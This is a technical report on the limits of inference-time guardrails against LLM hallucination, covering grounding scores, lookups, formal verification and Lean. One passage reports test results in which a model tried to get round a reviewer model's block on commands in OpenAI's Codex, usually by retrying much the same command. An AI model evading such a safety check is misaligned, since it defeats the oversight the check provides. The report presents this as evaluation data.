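# Limits of inference-time guardrails for preventing LLM hallucinations

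## What hallucinations and guardrails are

A large language model (LLM) produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from those its training has made probable. Probable text is often true, but nothing in the process guarantees it. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by the model. For systems that work from documents, the term can also mean, more narrowly, a plausible statement that the documents do not support.

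A guardrail is a check outside the model that runs at inference time, when the trained model is answering a user. It inspects the model's input or output and can block, flag or change the answer. Companies also use guardrails against abuse, leaks of private data and dangerous instructions, but this report is about guardrails against hallucination. These are appealing because a company can add one to a model that it did not train and cannot alter. Their weakness is that the fact needed to check an answer is usually unavailable at inference time.

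### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", which are two different faults. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes logical contradiction. Using one word for all of these does no harm for many purposes, because an unsupported statement is often false as well, but it can also be true.

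A customer asks a shop's online assistant how long they have to return a pair of headphones. The assistant is an LLM that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the shop's stored documents for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model then answers from the question and the passages. The search finds the returns policy page, which still lists a period of 30 days, although the shop cut it to 14 days last week.

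| Answer | Supported by the stored page? | True today? |
|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | No | No |
| "30 days" | Yes | No |
| "14 days" | No | Yes |

"60 days" is a hallucination under both definitions. "30 days" is grounded, meaning that the source supports it, and the assistant has done what the shop built it to do. But the answer is still false, and the shop will turn away a customer who relies on it and comes back on day 20. "14 days" is true, but anyone who audits the assistant against the stored page will mark it as a fault. The model might produce it as a lucky guess, or because the customer mentioned a sign in the shop window.

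Alansari and Luqman use an earlier survey's terms for this split. A factuality hallucination departs from real-world facts, and a faithfulness hallucination departs from the input. The second term is broader, since it also covers ignored instructions (a full paragraph where the user wanted one sentence) and reasoning that contradicts itself. An older pair of terms divides errors by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "60 days" does, while an extrinsic one adds something the source doesn't mention, such as a claim that the shop pays the return postage.

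Alansari and Luqman point out that extrinsic additions are often true. In their example, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. They call the reference text the "ground truth", a label that suits an exam with a reliable answer key but not the shop, where the reference text itself is wrong.

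### How often current models hallucinate

There is no general hallucination rate for late-2026 models. AI labs publish figures from their own tests, and each figure depends on what the test counts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4.2% probably doesn't mean that about one answer in 24 is wrong, because OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, apart from the tests of knowledge. The accompanying text describes an evaluation of "capability hallucination", in which Astra was three times less likely than its predecessor to misrepresent its own abilities and tools. That roughly matches the ratio between the two benchmark rates. If this is the same test, it would catch a shop's assistant that claims to have registered a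 return when it has no access to the order system, but it would not measure how often the assistant gets the return period wrong.

The reported rate also changed between archived copies of the announcement, as Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% when OpenAI republished the page, and 4.2% again a day later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed such changes to fixes and said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. A two-point change is about half of Astra's 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had published hardly any details of the test, not even the number of items.

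OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, separately tests for errors about the world. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removed identifying details, and ran the new model on them. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often the model repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the fastest, least deliberate settings. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to produce hallucinations, and it warns that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. A shop can therefore use the test to compare models, but not to predict how often a model will make errors with its own customers.

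Abstention, which means declining to answer, complicates the comparison further. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. An older pair of models shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

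| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI treats the share of all questions answered incorrectly as the hallucination rate, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Of the questions this model did answer, it got 54% wrong. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only one can badly mislead readers.

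### Where guardrails sit and what they do

Lamba and colleagues classify methods for handling hallucinations by when they act. Prevention changes the data or the training so that the model produces fewer hallucinations. Detection finds hallucinations after the model has produced them, and mitigation repairs or trims the output. Guardrails do detection and mitigation. They act on a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model, whereas the gap between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA is a difference between the models themselves.

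A guardrail in a RAG system can check the input, the retrieved documents or the output. An input check can stop a question that the shop's documents don't cover, such as one about import duty on headphones, before the model makes up an answer. A check on the retrieved documents can drop passages that are off topic or too old, but it can still miss a stale policy page. For example, a rule that rejects any page not reviewed in the past year will let through a page that somebody reviewed last month and that went out of date last week. An output check compares the finished answer with something else, such as the retrieved page or a second answer from the same model. Output checks slow the response, because the system must hold back at least a sentence until the check is done. Otherwise, it may have to retract words that the customer has already read.

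Once a guardrail has flagged an answer, the system can block it and send a refusal instead. It can also deliver the answer with a warning, which leaves the checking to the customer. It can rewrite the answer by cutting the doubtful sentence or correcting it to match the source. In the headphones case, a rewrite would change "60 days" to "30 days", which the source supports but which is still false. The system can also run the model again, often with the reason for the flag added to the prompt. Or it can pass the customer to a member of staff, who may have heard about the change to 14 days. Of these options, only passing the customer to staff or rerunning the model with a wider search can bring in a fact that the system never had.

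Blocking has the same effect as abstention in the SimpleQA figures. It turns wrong answers into missing ones, so it can lower the error rate, but it never adds a right answer. The customer also loses every right answer that blocking stops by mistake.

A retry may repeat the problem that the guardrail flagged, because it comes from the same model with mostly the same input. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, a second model reviews certain commands before they run. It blocks those it judges unsafe and sends back an instruction not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and in the great majority of those runs it tried much the same command again. GPT-6 Astra never did so. These were checks on actions, and the rate for factual answers could be quite different.

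### What a guardrail measures

Ground truth is the fact that determines whether an answer is correct. For the headphones, it is the return period in force today. That fact exists, perhaps in an email from the manager, but neither the assistant nor its guardrail can access it. If the guardrail had dependable access to it, the shop could send customers the fact directly and would hardly need the model's answer. Ground truth is available for some questions, such as sums that a program can recompute. For most others, a guardrail has to rely on a proxy signal, a measurable quantity used in place of ground truth because it tends to correlate with correctness.

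Most methods in use rely on one of four proxy signals: support in a document, agreement between several answers to the same question, the probability the model assigns to its own words, and another model's judgment. In their survey, Alansari and Luqman find a weakness in each corresponding family of methods. Checks against retrieved documents are extremely sensitive to the quality of those documents. Checks on the model's confidence often miss errors the model makes with high confidence, and comparisons between repeated answers struggle with subtle factual errors. Detectors that learn from labelled examples need good labels. Alansari and Luqman therefore recommend combining methods.

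Combining methods helps when they fail on different answers. With the stale page, all four signals fail because they all depend on the same document. The page fully supports "30 days". If the model runs ten times on that page, it will very likely answer "30 days" every time and assign the answer a high probability, and a second model that receives the page will approve it.

Guardrails also differ in the kind of result they return. A rule-based guardrail gives a definite yes or no. For the shop, it might be a pattern match that blocks any answer containing a number of days that isn't on the retrieved page. A score-based guardrail computes a number from a proxy signal and acts when the number crosses a threshold. It might use a small model to estimate how likely it is that the page supports the answer, and block everything below 0.5. The score can handle paraphrases such as "you have a month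 or so", where the pattern match finds no number to compare. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the estimate will sometimes be wrong. A definite result can also be wrong, because the pattern match allows "30 days" whenever that number is on the page, even if the answer is false.

Tests of guardrails often report recall, the share of hallucinations that the guardrail flags, and the false positive rate, the share of other answers that it flags. Both depend on whether the tester counts unsupported answers or false answers as hallucinations. Suppose that in the week after the policy change the assistant answers the headphones question 100 times, saying "30 days" 90 times, "60 days" six times and "14 days" four times. A guardrail that detects missing support perfectly will flag the ten "60 days" and "14 days" answers. If the tester counts unsupported answers, its recall is 100% and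 its false positive rate is zero. If the tester counts false answers, it has caught six out of 96, a recall of about 6%, and has flagged all four correct answers, a false positive rate of 100%.

The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to scores. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing scores, but the shop can't use it to determine how many wrong answers will get past its chosen threshold.

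## What rules can enforce: format, allowed values, lookups and proofs

A rule-based guardrail tests for a property that an answer either has or lacks, such as being valid JSON or citing a case that is in the database. A correctly written rule makes no mistakes about that property, but how many hallucinations it stops depends on how often false answers lack the property. A rule can test truth itself only in formalized domains such as arithmetic, where a computation can check the answer, or where somebody keeps a complete and current register of the facts, such as the list of packages in a software repository.

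### Patterns, schemas and constrained decoding

The simplest rules check the form of the text. A regular expression, a compact notation for patterns of characters, can find every web address in an answer, or every number followed by "days". Han, Avestimehr and He (2025), in *Bridging the Safety Gap*, describe a guardrail system called Wildflare, in which small rule-based programs called wrappers edit the model's output. One wrapper handled malicious web addresses in 1.06 seconds per query, with 100% accuracy and no further call to a model. But Han and colleagues point out that wrappers can't evaluate what a text means. A rule for malicious addresses usually combines a pattern that finds the address with a list of sites known to be dangerous. If a model makes up a link to a page that never existed, the address isn't on the list, and the customer gets a dead link.

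A schema specifies which fields an answer must contain and what type of value each may hold. For the shop with the headphones, it might require a whole number in a field called return_days. Both 14 and 60 would satisfy that schema.

Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model is writing. An LLM writes in pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program tracks which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then divides each allowed token's probability, p(t), by the total probability of the allowed tokens, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The output always fits the schema unless it hits the length limit before it is complete.

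Rescaling can turn an abstention into a guess. Suppose the search finds no returns page, and the assistant's probabilities for its first token are 70% for "I", as in "I can't find that", 18% for "30", 9% for "60" and 3% for "14". The schema rules out "I", so Z is 0.3, and the three numbers' probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. The assistant would have declined to answer seven times in ten without the schema, but now it always gives a number, and it gives "60" more than three times as often. A schema that also accepts an empty value avoids this, provided the model outputs the empty value when it should.

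Because the program looks only one token ahead, it can also favour an answer that the model rates as unlikely. For example, a field may accept only "refund" or "store credit". The model starts with "refund" 40% of the time and with "store" 60% of the time, but after "store" it nearly always continues with "manager decides", and only 10% of the time with "credit". Without the constraint, it would write "refund" in 40% of runs and "store credit" in 6%. With the constraint, "store" is still a valid first token, but only "credit" can follow it, so the output is "store credit" in 60% of runs. The shop could avoid this distortion by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid answer, but this takes more computation.

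### Allowed values and numbers from the source

A list of allowed values restricts the answer further. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide to a guardrail product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a leave type that must be parental, medical, bereavement or personal. With this list, an assistant for a company's staff cannot invent "wellness leave", but it can still classify leave for a funeral as medical. If none of the values fits, the assistant has to choose a wrong one, so AWS recommends adding a value such as OTHER or NONE.

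The shop's pattern match for days can be extended to every number, so that the rule blocks an answer if any of its numbers is missing from the source. Suppose the staff handbook gives full-time employees 16 weeks of parental leave and part-time employees 8. The rule blocks an answer that offers 20 weeks. But it passes the false answer that part-time employees get 16 weeks, because 16 is in the handbook. It also blocks the correct answer "24 weeks in total" for a couple where one person works full time and the other part time.

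A programmer can loosen the rule so that it converts units and accepts sums, but each allowance lets more false numbers through. A page with 20 different numbers has 190 pairs of numbers, so a rule that accepts the sum of any two may pass up to 190 more values, most of them meaningless. Long sources also weaken the rule, since a whole handbook probably contains almost every small number.

### Whether the cited thing exists

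Format rules and number checks use only information the system already has, while a lookup adds new information. A program takes a name from the answer and searches for it in a register, such as a court database, an index of scientific papers or a software repository.

In 2023, lawyers in a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, a citation to page 1339 of volume 925 in a series of law reports. That page exists, but it is part of an unrelated decision, *J.D. v. Azar*. To catch the false citation, a lookup would have had to check the case name as well as the volume and page.

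Now suppose an assistant supports the same claim with *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155. The US Supreme Court did decide that case in 1999, and it concerns an airline passenger's injuries. But the Court held that a passenger with no claim under the air travel treaty cannot sue under local law instead. The decision doesn't establish that bankruptcy pauses the deadline.

| Citation for the bankruptcy claim | Page exists? | Named case is there? | Case supports the claim? |
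|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 | Yes | No | No |
| *Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | Yes | Yes | No |

A lookup can fill in the two middle columns with near certainty because court databases are nearly complete. The last column depends on what the decision means, which a guardrail can only estimate with a score.

Commercial legal research tools can give wrong answers even when the cases they cite exist. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), put more than 200 legal questions to tools that search their publishers' own databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. The tests date from 2024, so these rates don't describe today's tools. In one answer,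 Lexis+ AI presented the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. An existence lookup can't catch this error, because the case is real and did once establish that test. A citator, an index of how later courts have treated each decision, would catch it.

Many people still don't run even the basic lookup. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material, and it had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. In medicine, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, they found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

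Topaz's group used AI to tell invented references from real ones whose titles had, for example, been informally shortened. An exact match on the title would have flagged both. A looser match accepts the shortened titles but may also accept an invented title that resembles a real one. Invented references often have real parts, too. Retraction Watch describes an editorial in an education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or author names. Some of them linked real scholars to articles they hadn't written. Searching for the author and the journal separately would find both, so a lookup has to match the whole record.

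A paper can also exist but no longer count as evidence because it has been retracted. In a study covered by the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and colleagues asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A guardrail can check for retractions too, but it needs an up-to-date list of them.

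A software package repository is a complete register, because it determines which packages anybody can install from it. Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), had 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Almost 20% of the packages the code called for did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. A lookup would have caught every such name on the day of the study, but it may not do so a month later, because anybody can register an unused name. When the researchers reran a sample of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious code under them. The lookup then passes those packages because they exist. A company can protect itself by allowing only packages its own staff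 have vetted, but that rule also blocks every good package they have not yet vetted.

### Checks that recompute the answer

A program can work out the right answer for some claims. If an assistant tells someone who works three days a week that they get 60% of 16 weeks' leave, or 9.6 weeks, a calculator will confirm the multiplication. But the answer is wrong because the model used the wrong calculation. The handbook gives part-time employees 8 weeks, whatever their hours.

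Database queries have the same gap. If a user asks for the last day a customer can return an order, a model might write a query that adds 14 days to the order date. The database will return an exact date, but it will be too early if the 14 days start at delivery.

Software tests establish what a program does on the inputs tested. Suppose a model writes a function that calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by 4. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it will pass a test suite that uses only those years, but it is wrong for 2100. A proof can cover every input. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs that a computer can check. Its creator, Leo de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. "Correct"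 here means that the code meets its specification, which somebody still has to get right.

### Translating a policy into logic

Most answers are prose, which no calculator can check directly. Automated Reasoning checks, part of AWS's Bedrock Guardrails, translate the prose into logic first.

The customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and LLMs extract variables and rules from it. In AWS's example, a rule makes full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months eligible for parental leave. In symbols:

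(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

The service also produces a fidelity report, which links each rule to the sentences it came from and gives two scores between 0 and 1. One estimates how much of the document the rules cover, and the other estimates how faithfully they represent it. The customer is supposed to review the rules before using them.

When an employee asks a question, several LLMs independently translate the question and the assistant's answer into premises and claims. Suppose an employee says they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, then asks whether they can take parental leave. If the assistant says yes, the translation has two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.

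The next step uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver checks whether the claim can be true given the rules and premises, and whether it can be false.

| Can be true? | Can be false? | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | VALID | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible" |
| No | Yes | INVALID | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible" |
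| Yes | Yes | SATISFIABLE | Full-time, length of service not given: "You are eligible" |
| No | No | IMPOSSIBLE | The employee is both full-time and part-time |

Three other results mean that the solver reached no verdict: the translators' outputs differed, the input was too complex, or some of the text matched none of the variables. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings without blocking anything, and the customer's own software determines whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the employee for more information.

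AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound if the translation is correct, but warns that the translation "may contain errors" because LLMs do it. A translation error can make the solver fail to prove a correct answer or prove a false one. For example, an employee writes that they are full-time and have worked there for "2 years". If the description of tenureMonths doesn't mention converting years to months, a translator may set the variable to 2. The rule then doesn't apply, and the correct answer "You are eligible" is returned as only SATISFIABLE. In a more dangerous case, the employee has worked 18 months in total but returned from a break five months ago. If the policy counts only continuous service and the translators still enter 18, the solver will prove that the employee is eligible, which is false.

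The rules may also be wrong. If the handbook says that *only* full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for leave, the rule above has the implication backwards. It makes everyone who meets the conditions eligible, but it doesn't exclude anyone else. An assistant that promises leave to a full-time employee after six months contradicts the handbook but not the rule, so the verdict is SATISFIABLE when it should be INVALID. And if the handbook is out of date, like the shop's returns page, the guardrail will enforce the old policy even if the translation is perfect.

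The check doesn't cover text that the variables don't capture. AWS's example is the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is fake, the verdict may be VALID. The service will probably list the fake note among the parts it didn't translate, so a customer who reads only the verdict will miss it. AWS's page for programmers, *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, defines a VALID finding as one whose claims are "definitively true", but they are true only if the rules and premises are correct.

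To catch bad translations, the service measures what share of the translating models produced logically equivalent versions, and the customer sets the minimum share. Raising this threshold lets fewer mistranslations through but leaves more inputs without a verdict. The rule-based guardrail therefore contains a score-based one, which uses agreement between models as a proxy for a faithful translation. If all the models overlook the gap in the employee's service, their translations will agree and the check will miss the error.

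AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which isn't the share of hallucinations the service catches. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AWS researchers on the same approach, reports soundness above 99%, meaning that the system very rarely certified a statement that didn't follow from the policy. Soundness is valuable, but a checker that certified nothing would score 100%. Customers also need to know how many correct answers the service certifies, since it may hold up the rest.

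### How often the translation fails

Error rates in translating text into logic vary widely with the text and the model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tested 3,000 LLM translations of texts from LongFaithCheck, a deliberately hard set. Of these translations, 1,288 were not well-formed logic, and only 692 (23.1%) matched the reference translation. On three easier sets, between 66% and 74% matched. A solver would have rejected the malformed translations, so the dangerous ones are the roughly 1,000 that were well-formed but wrong.

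Having a second model review the translations helped little in this test. Judges built on Mistral and Phi models accepted 97.8% and 96.2% of correct translations, but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of incorrect ones. Stronger models would probably do better.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a check that makes more use of the solver. An LLM translates a statement into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they are not, the method locates the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. The method compares two formulas because a solver can often decide whether they have the same meaning, while no program can decide this for a formula and an English sentence. They tried the method on the Texas legal codes on transport and on parks and wildlife.

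However, the two formulas can match even when the first translation is wrong. Suppose it reads "a licence or a permit" as "one or the other but not both". An accurate translation back into English will include "but not both", so the second formula will match the first and the check will miss the error. Strict versions of the method also reject too much. In the *FOL-Proof* tests, they rejected almost everything and barely beat a rule that rejects every translation.

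The most encouraging figure comes from *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), which inspected 50 randomly chosen reasoning steps that a solver had confirmed and found 46 of the translations faithful. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Three of the other four translations made a stronger claim than the original text. If the solver proves the stronger claim from faithfully translated support, the weaker original is true as well, but the error does harm when a later step relies on the stronger version. The fourth changed the meaning and could have produced a false pass.

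A model's output doesn't need to be translated if it is already formal. When an AI agent issues a refund, it sends a command with a fixed name and fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks such commands against a policy, using a procedure proved correct in Lean. The guarantee depends on the formal policy and on trusted inputs, so people still have to review the policy, and the order records have to be right. It also covers only the agent's actions, so an agent could handle a refund correctly and still misinform the customer about the returns period.

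### Proofs in mathematics

Rules can come closest to testing truth in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour to formalize. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

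Lean accepts a proof only if a small core program, the kernel, can verify every step. A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. Such bugs are rare, but the release notes of Lean (2026) record one that was fixed that July. A much more common problem is that the kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, and that statement may not mean what the accompanying prose means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

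In that case the mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistranslation that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. For example, a claim about every natural number below zero is always true, because there are no such numbers, so Lean will accept a proof of it. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) looked for such faults in the output of seven systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean in one attempt. Among the outputs that Lean had accepted as well-formed, an automated check rejected 145 as unfaithful, and a further review confirmed 132 of these as translation errors. Many were blatant, such as statements that were true by definition or a placeholder meaning "true". The more capable general models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had three rejections, one of which was a real error.

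The largest test so far of proof checking on AI output began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. Lean would very probably have exposed the error, since a proof with a false step doesn't compile. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a note in which OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

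Having Lean code did not always mean that a paper's main result was formally proved. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the central theorem in its code is only a corollary from partway through the paper, not the conjecture itself. OpenAI released the code to accompany the papers, with some formalizations apparently unfinished, and didn't claim that it proved every main result, but someone who saw only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

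A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the prose in a few minutes. But the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code just to state, because Lean's main library still lacks some of the concepts. Axiom, an AI company, has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions, and the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem with them.

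## Grounding scores: support from a source in place of truth

Most questions a company's assistant receives can't be settled by a register or a proof, but the company often has a document that covers them. A grounding check is a score-based guardrail that estimates how well the retrieved documents support an answer and acts when the score falls below a threshold. It suits RAG systems, which already have the documents. But the scoring model can misjudge support, and a well-supported answer can still be false.

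### From an answer to a score

A source may support only part of an answer, so the check usually starts by splitting the answer into claims. "You can return the headphones within 30 days, and we pay the postage" makes two claims, and the returns page may not mention postage. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, an LLM breaks each answer into short statements that make sense on their own. The check in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim, and the source has to support all of it. For the film *Titanic*, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" counts as unsupported, although Winslet did star in it.

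The next step is to compare each claim with the source, and the cheapest way to do this uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the texts have less in common. But two texts can be similar without one supporting the other. "You have 30 days to return them" and "You have 60 days to return them" differ by one word, so their embeddings will be very close.

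An entailment model tests for support more directly. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Given a passage and a claim, the model estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers train such models on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. For the shop's page, a good model should rate "60 days" as a contradiction and "we pay the postage" as neither. *HalluScan* finds the passage closest in meaning to each claim and tests the claim against that passage alone. If the search picks the wrong passage, a supported claim will look unsupported.

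A developer can also give an LLM the source and the answer and ask whether the source supports the answer. This is slower, but the LLM can reason through several steps before giving a verdict.

The check then has to combine the scores of the separate claims. *HalluScan* subtracts the average entailment probability from 1:

hallucination score = 1 − (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Averaging can hide a single false claim in a long answer. If nine claims each have a 0.98 probability of being supported and an invented tenth has 0.03, the average is 0.885, well above a threshold of 0.7. Google's overall score behaves similarly because it approximates the share of claims that the source supports. An answer with one correct sentence about *Titanic* and the sentence about Brad Pitt scored 0.54, but with nine correct sentences it would probably score around 0.9.

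The developer could use the lowest claim score instead of the average. That would catch the invented claim, but it would also make long answers more vulnerable to scoring errors. If the check wrongly fails 2% of good claims, and these errors are independent, it will block 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of correct answers with ten claims.

### The checks in Amazon Bedrock and NVIDIA NeMo

Bedrock Guardrails, the AWS product that includes Automated Reasoning checks, also has a grounding check. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the customer's software supplies a source, the user's question and the model's answer, and the service returns two scores. The grounding score estimates whether the source supports the answer, and the relevance score estimates whether the answer addresses the question. In AWS's example, the source names the capitals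 of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" is true and supported but gets a low relevance score.

The customer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. AWS doesn't allow a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. If both thresholds are 0.7, the service treats any answer that scores below 0.7 on either measure as a hallucination and blocks it. The true statement about London would therefore count as a hallucination, even though it fits neither of the usual definitions.

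The source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000 and the answer 5,000. A large company's staff handbook may exceed the source limit, in which case the customer has to choose which parts to send. When the customer sends several sources, the service merges them and evaluates them together.

AWS offers the check in two tiers. In the Classic tier, anything the source doesn't state lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier can handle reasoning and conversation, and it scores answers that say the same thing in different words more consistently. Classic is the default, and if a programmer updates a Standard guardrail without specifying the tier, the service resets it to Classic. Because the two tiers can score the same answer differently, AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds whenever they change tier. After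 an accidental reset, nobody would know to retest, and the shop might notice only that its assistant had started refusing more questions.

Many assistants stream their answers, showing users the words as the model writes them, which creates another problem. The relevance check processes an answer in chunks and counts the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is. The service therefore can't judge an answer irrelevant until it has processed the last chunk, and by then the user may have read all of it.

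NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library includes a simpler check that prompts an LLM. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* explains that the LLM receives the retrieved passages as "evidence" and the answer as a "hypothesis", and replies yes or no. The library converts the reply to a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the answer if the score is below 0.5. NVIDIA uses a number only to match the format of the library's other checks. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would probably change nothing, because the LLM cannot express partial support.

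NVIDIA's documentation gives "yes" two meanings. Under the sample prompt, the LLM must judge whether the evidence entails the answer, without using outside knowledge. But according to the accompanying instructions for programmers, the LLM must reply yes "if the response is factually correct". Given the stale returns page, an LLM that follows the prompt will reply yes to "30 days", because the page entails that answer even though it is false. A programmer who has read the instructions could take the resulting score of 1 as confirmation that the period is right.

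The programmer must switch the check on before each answer that needs it, so that small talk can skip it, and it switches itself off afterwards. If the programmer forgets, the answer goes out unchecked. The check can also block a good answer when a reasoning model does the scoring. These models write out a long chain of thought before they reply, and if one reaches its length limit before giving a verdict, the library scores the answer 0 and blocks it.

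### Supported answers that are false, and true ones that are not supported

Suppose the shop's returns page also requires customers to show a receipt, and that this rule hasn't changed. The assistant's possible answers then cover all four combinations of support and truth:

| | True today | False today |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the page** | "You need the receipt" | "You have 30 days" |
| **Not supported by the page** | "You have 14 days" | "You have 60 days" |

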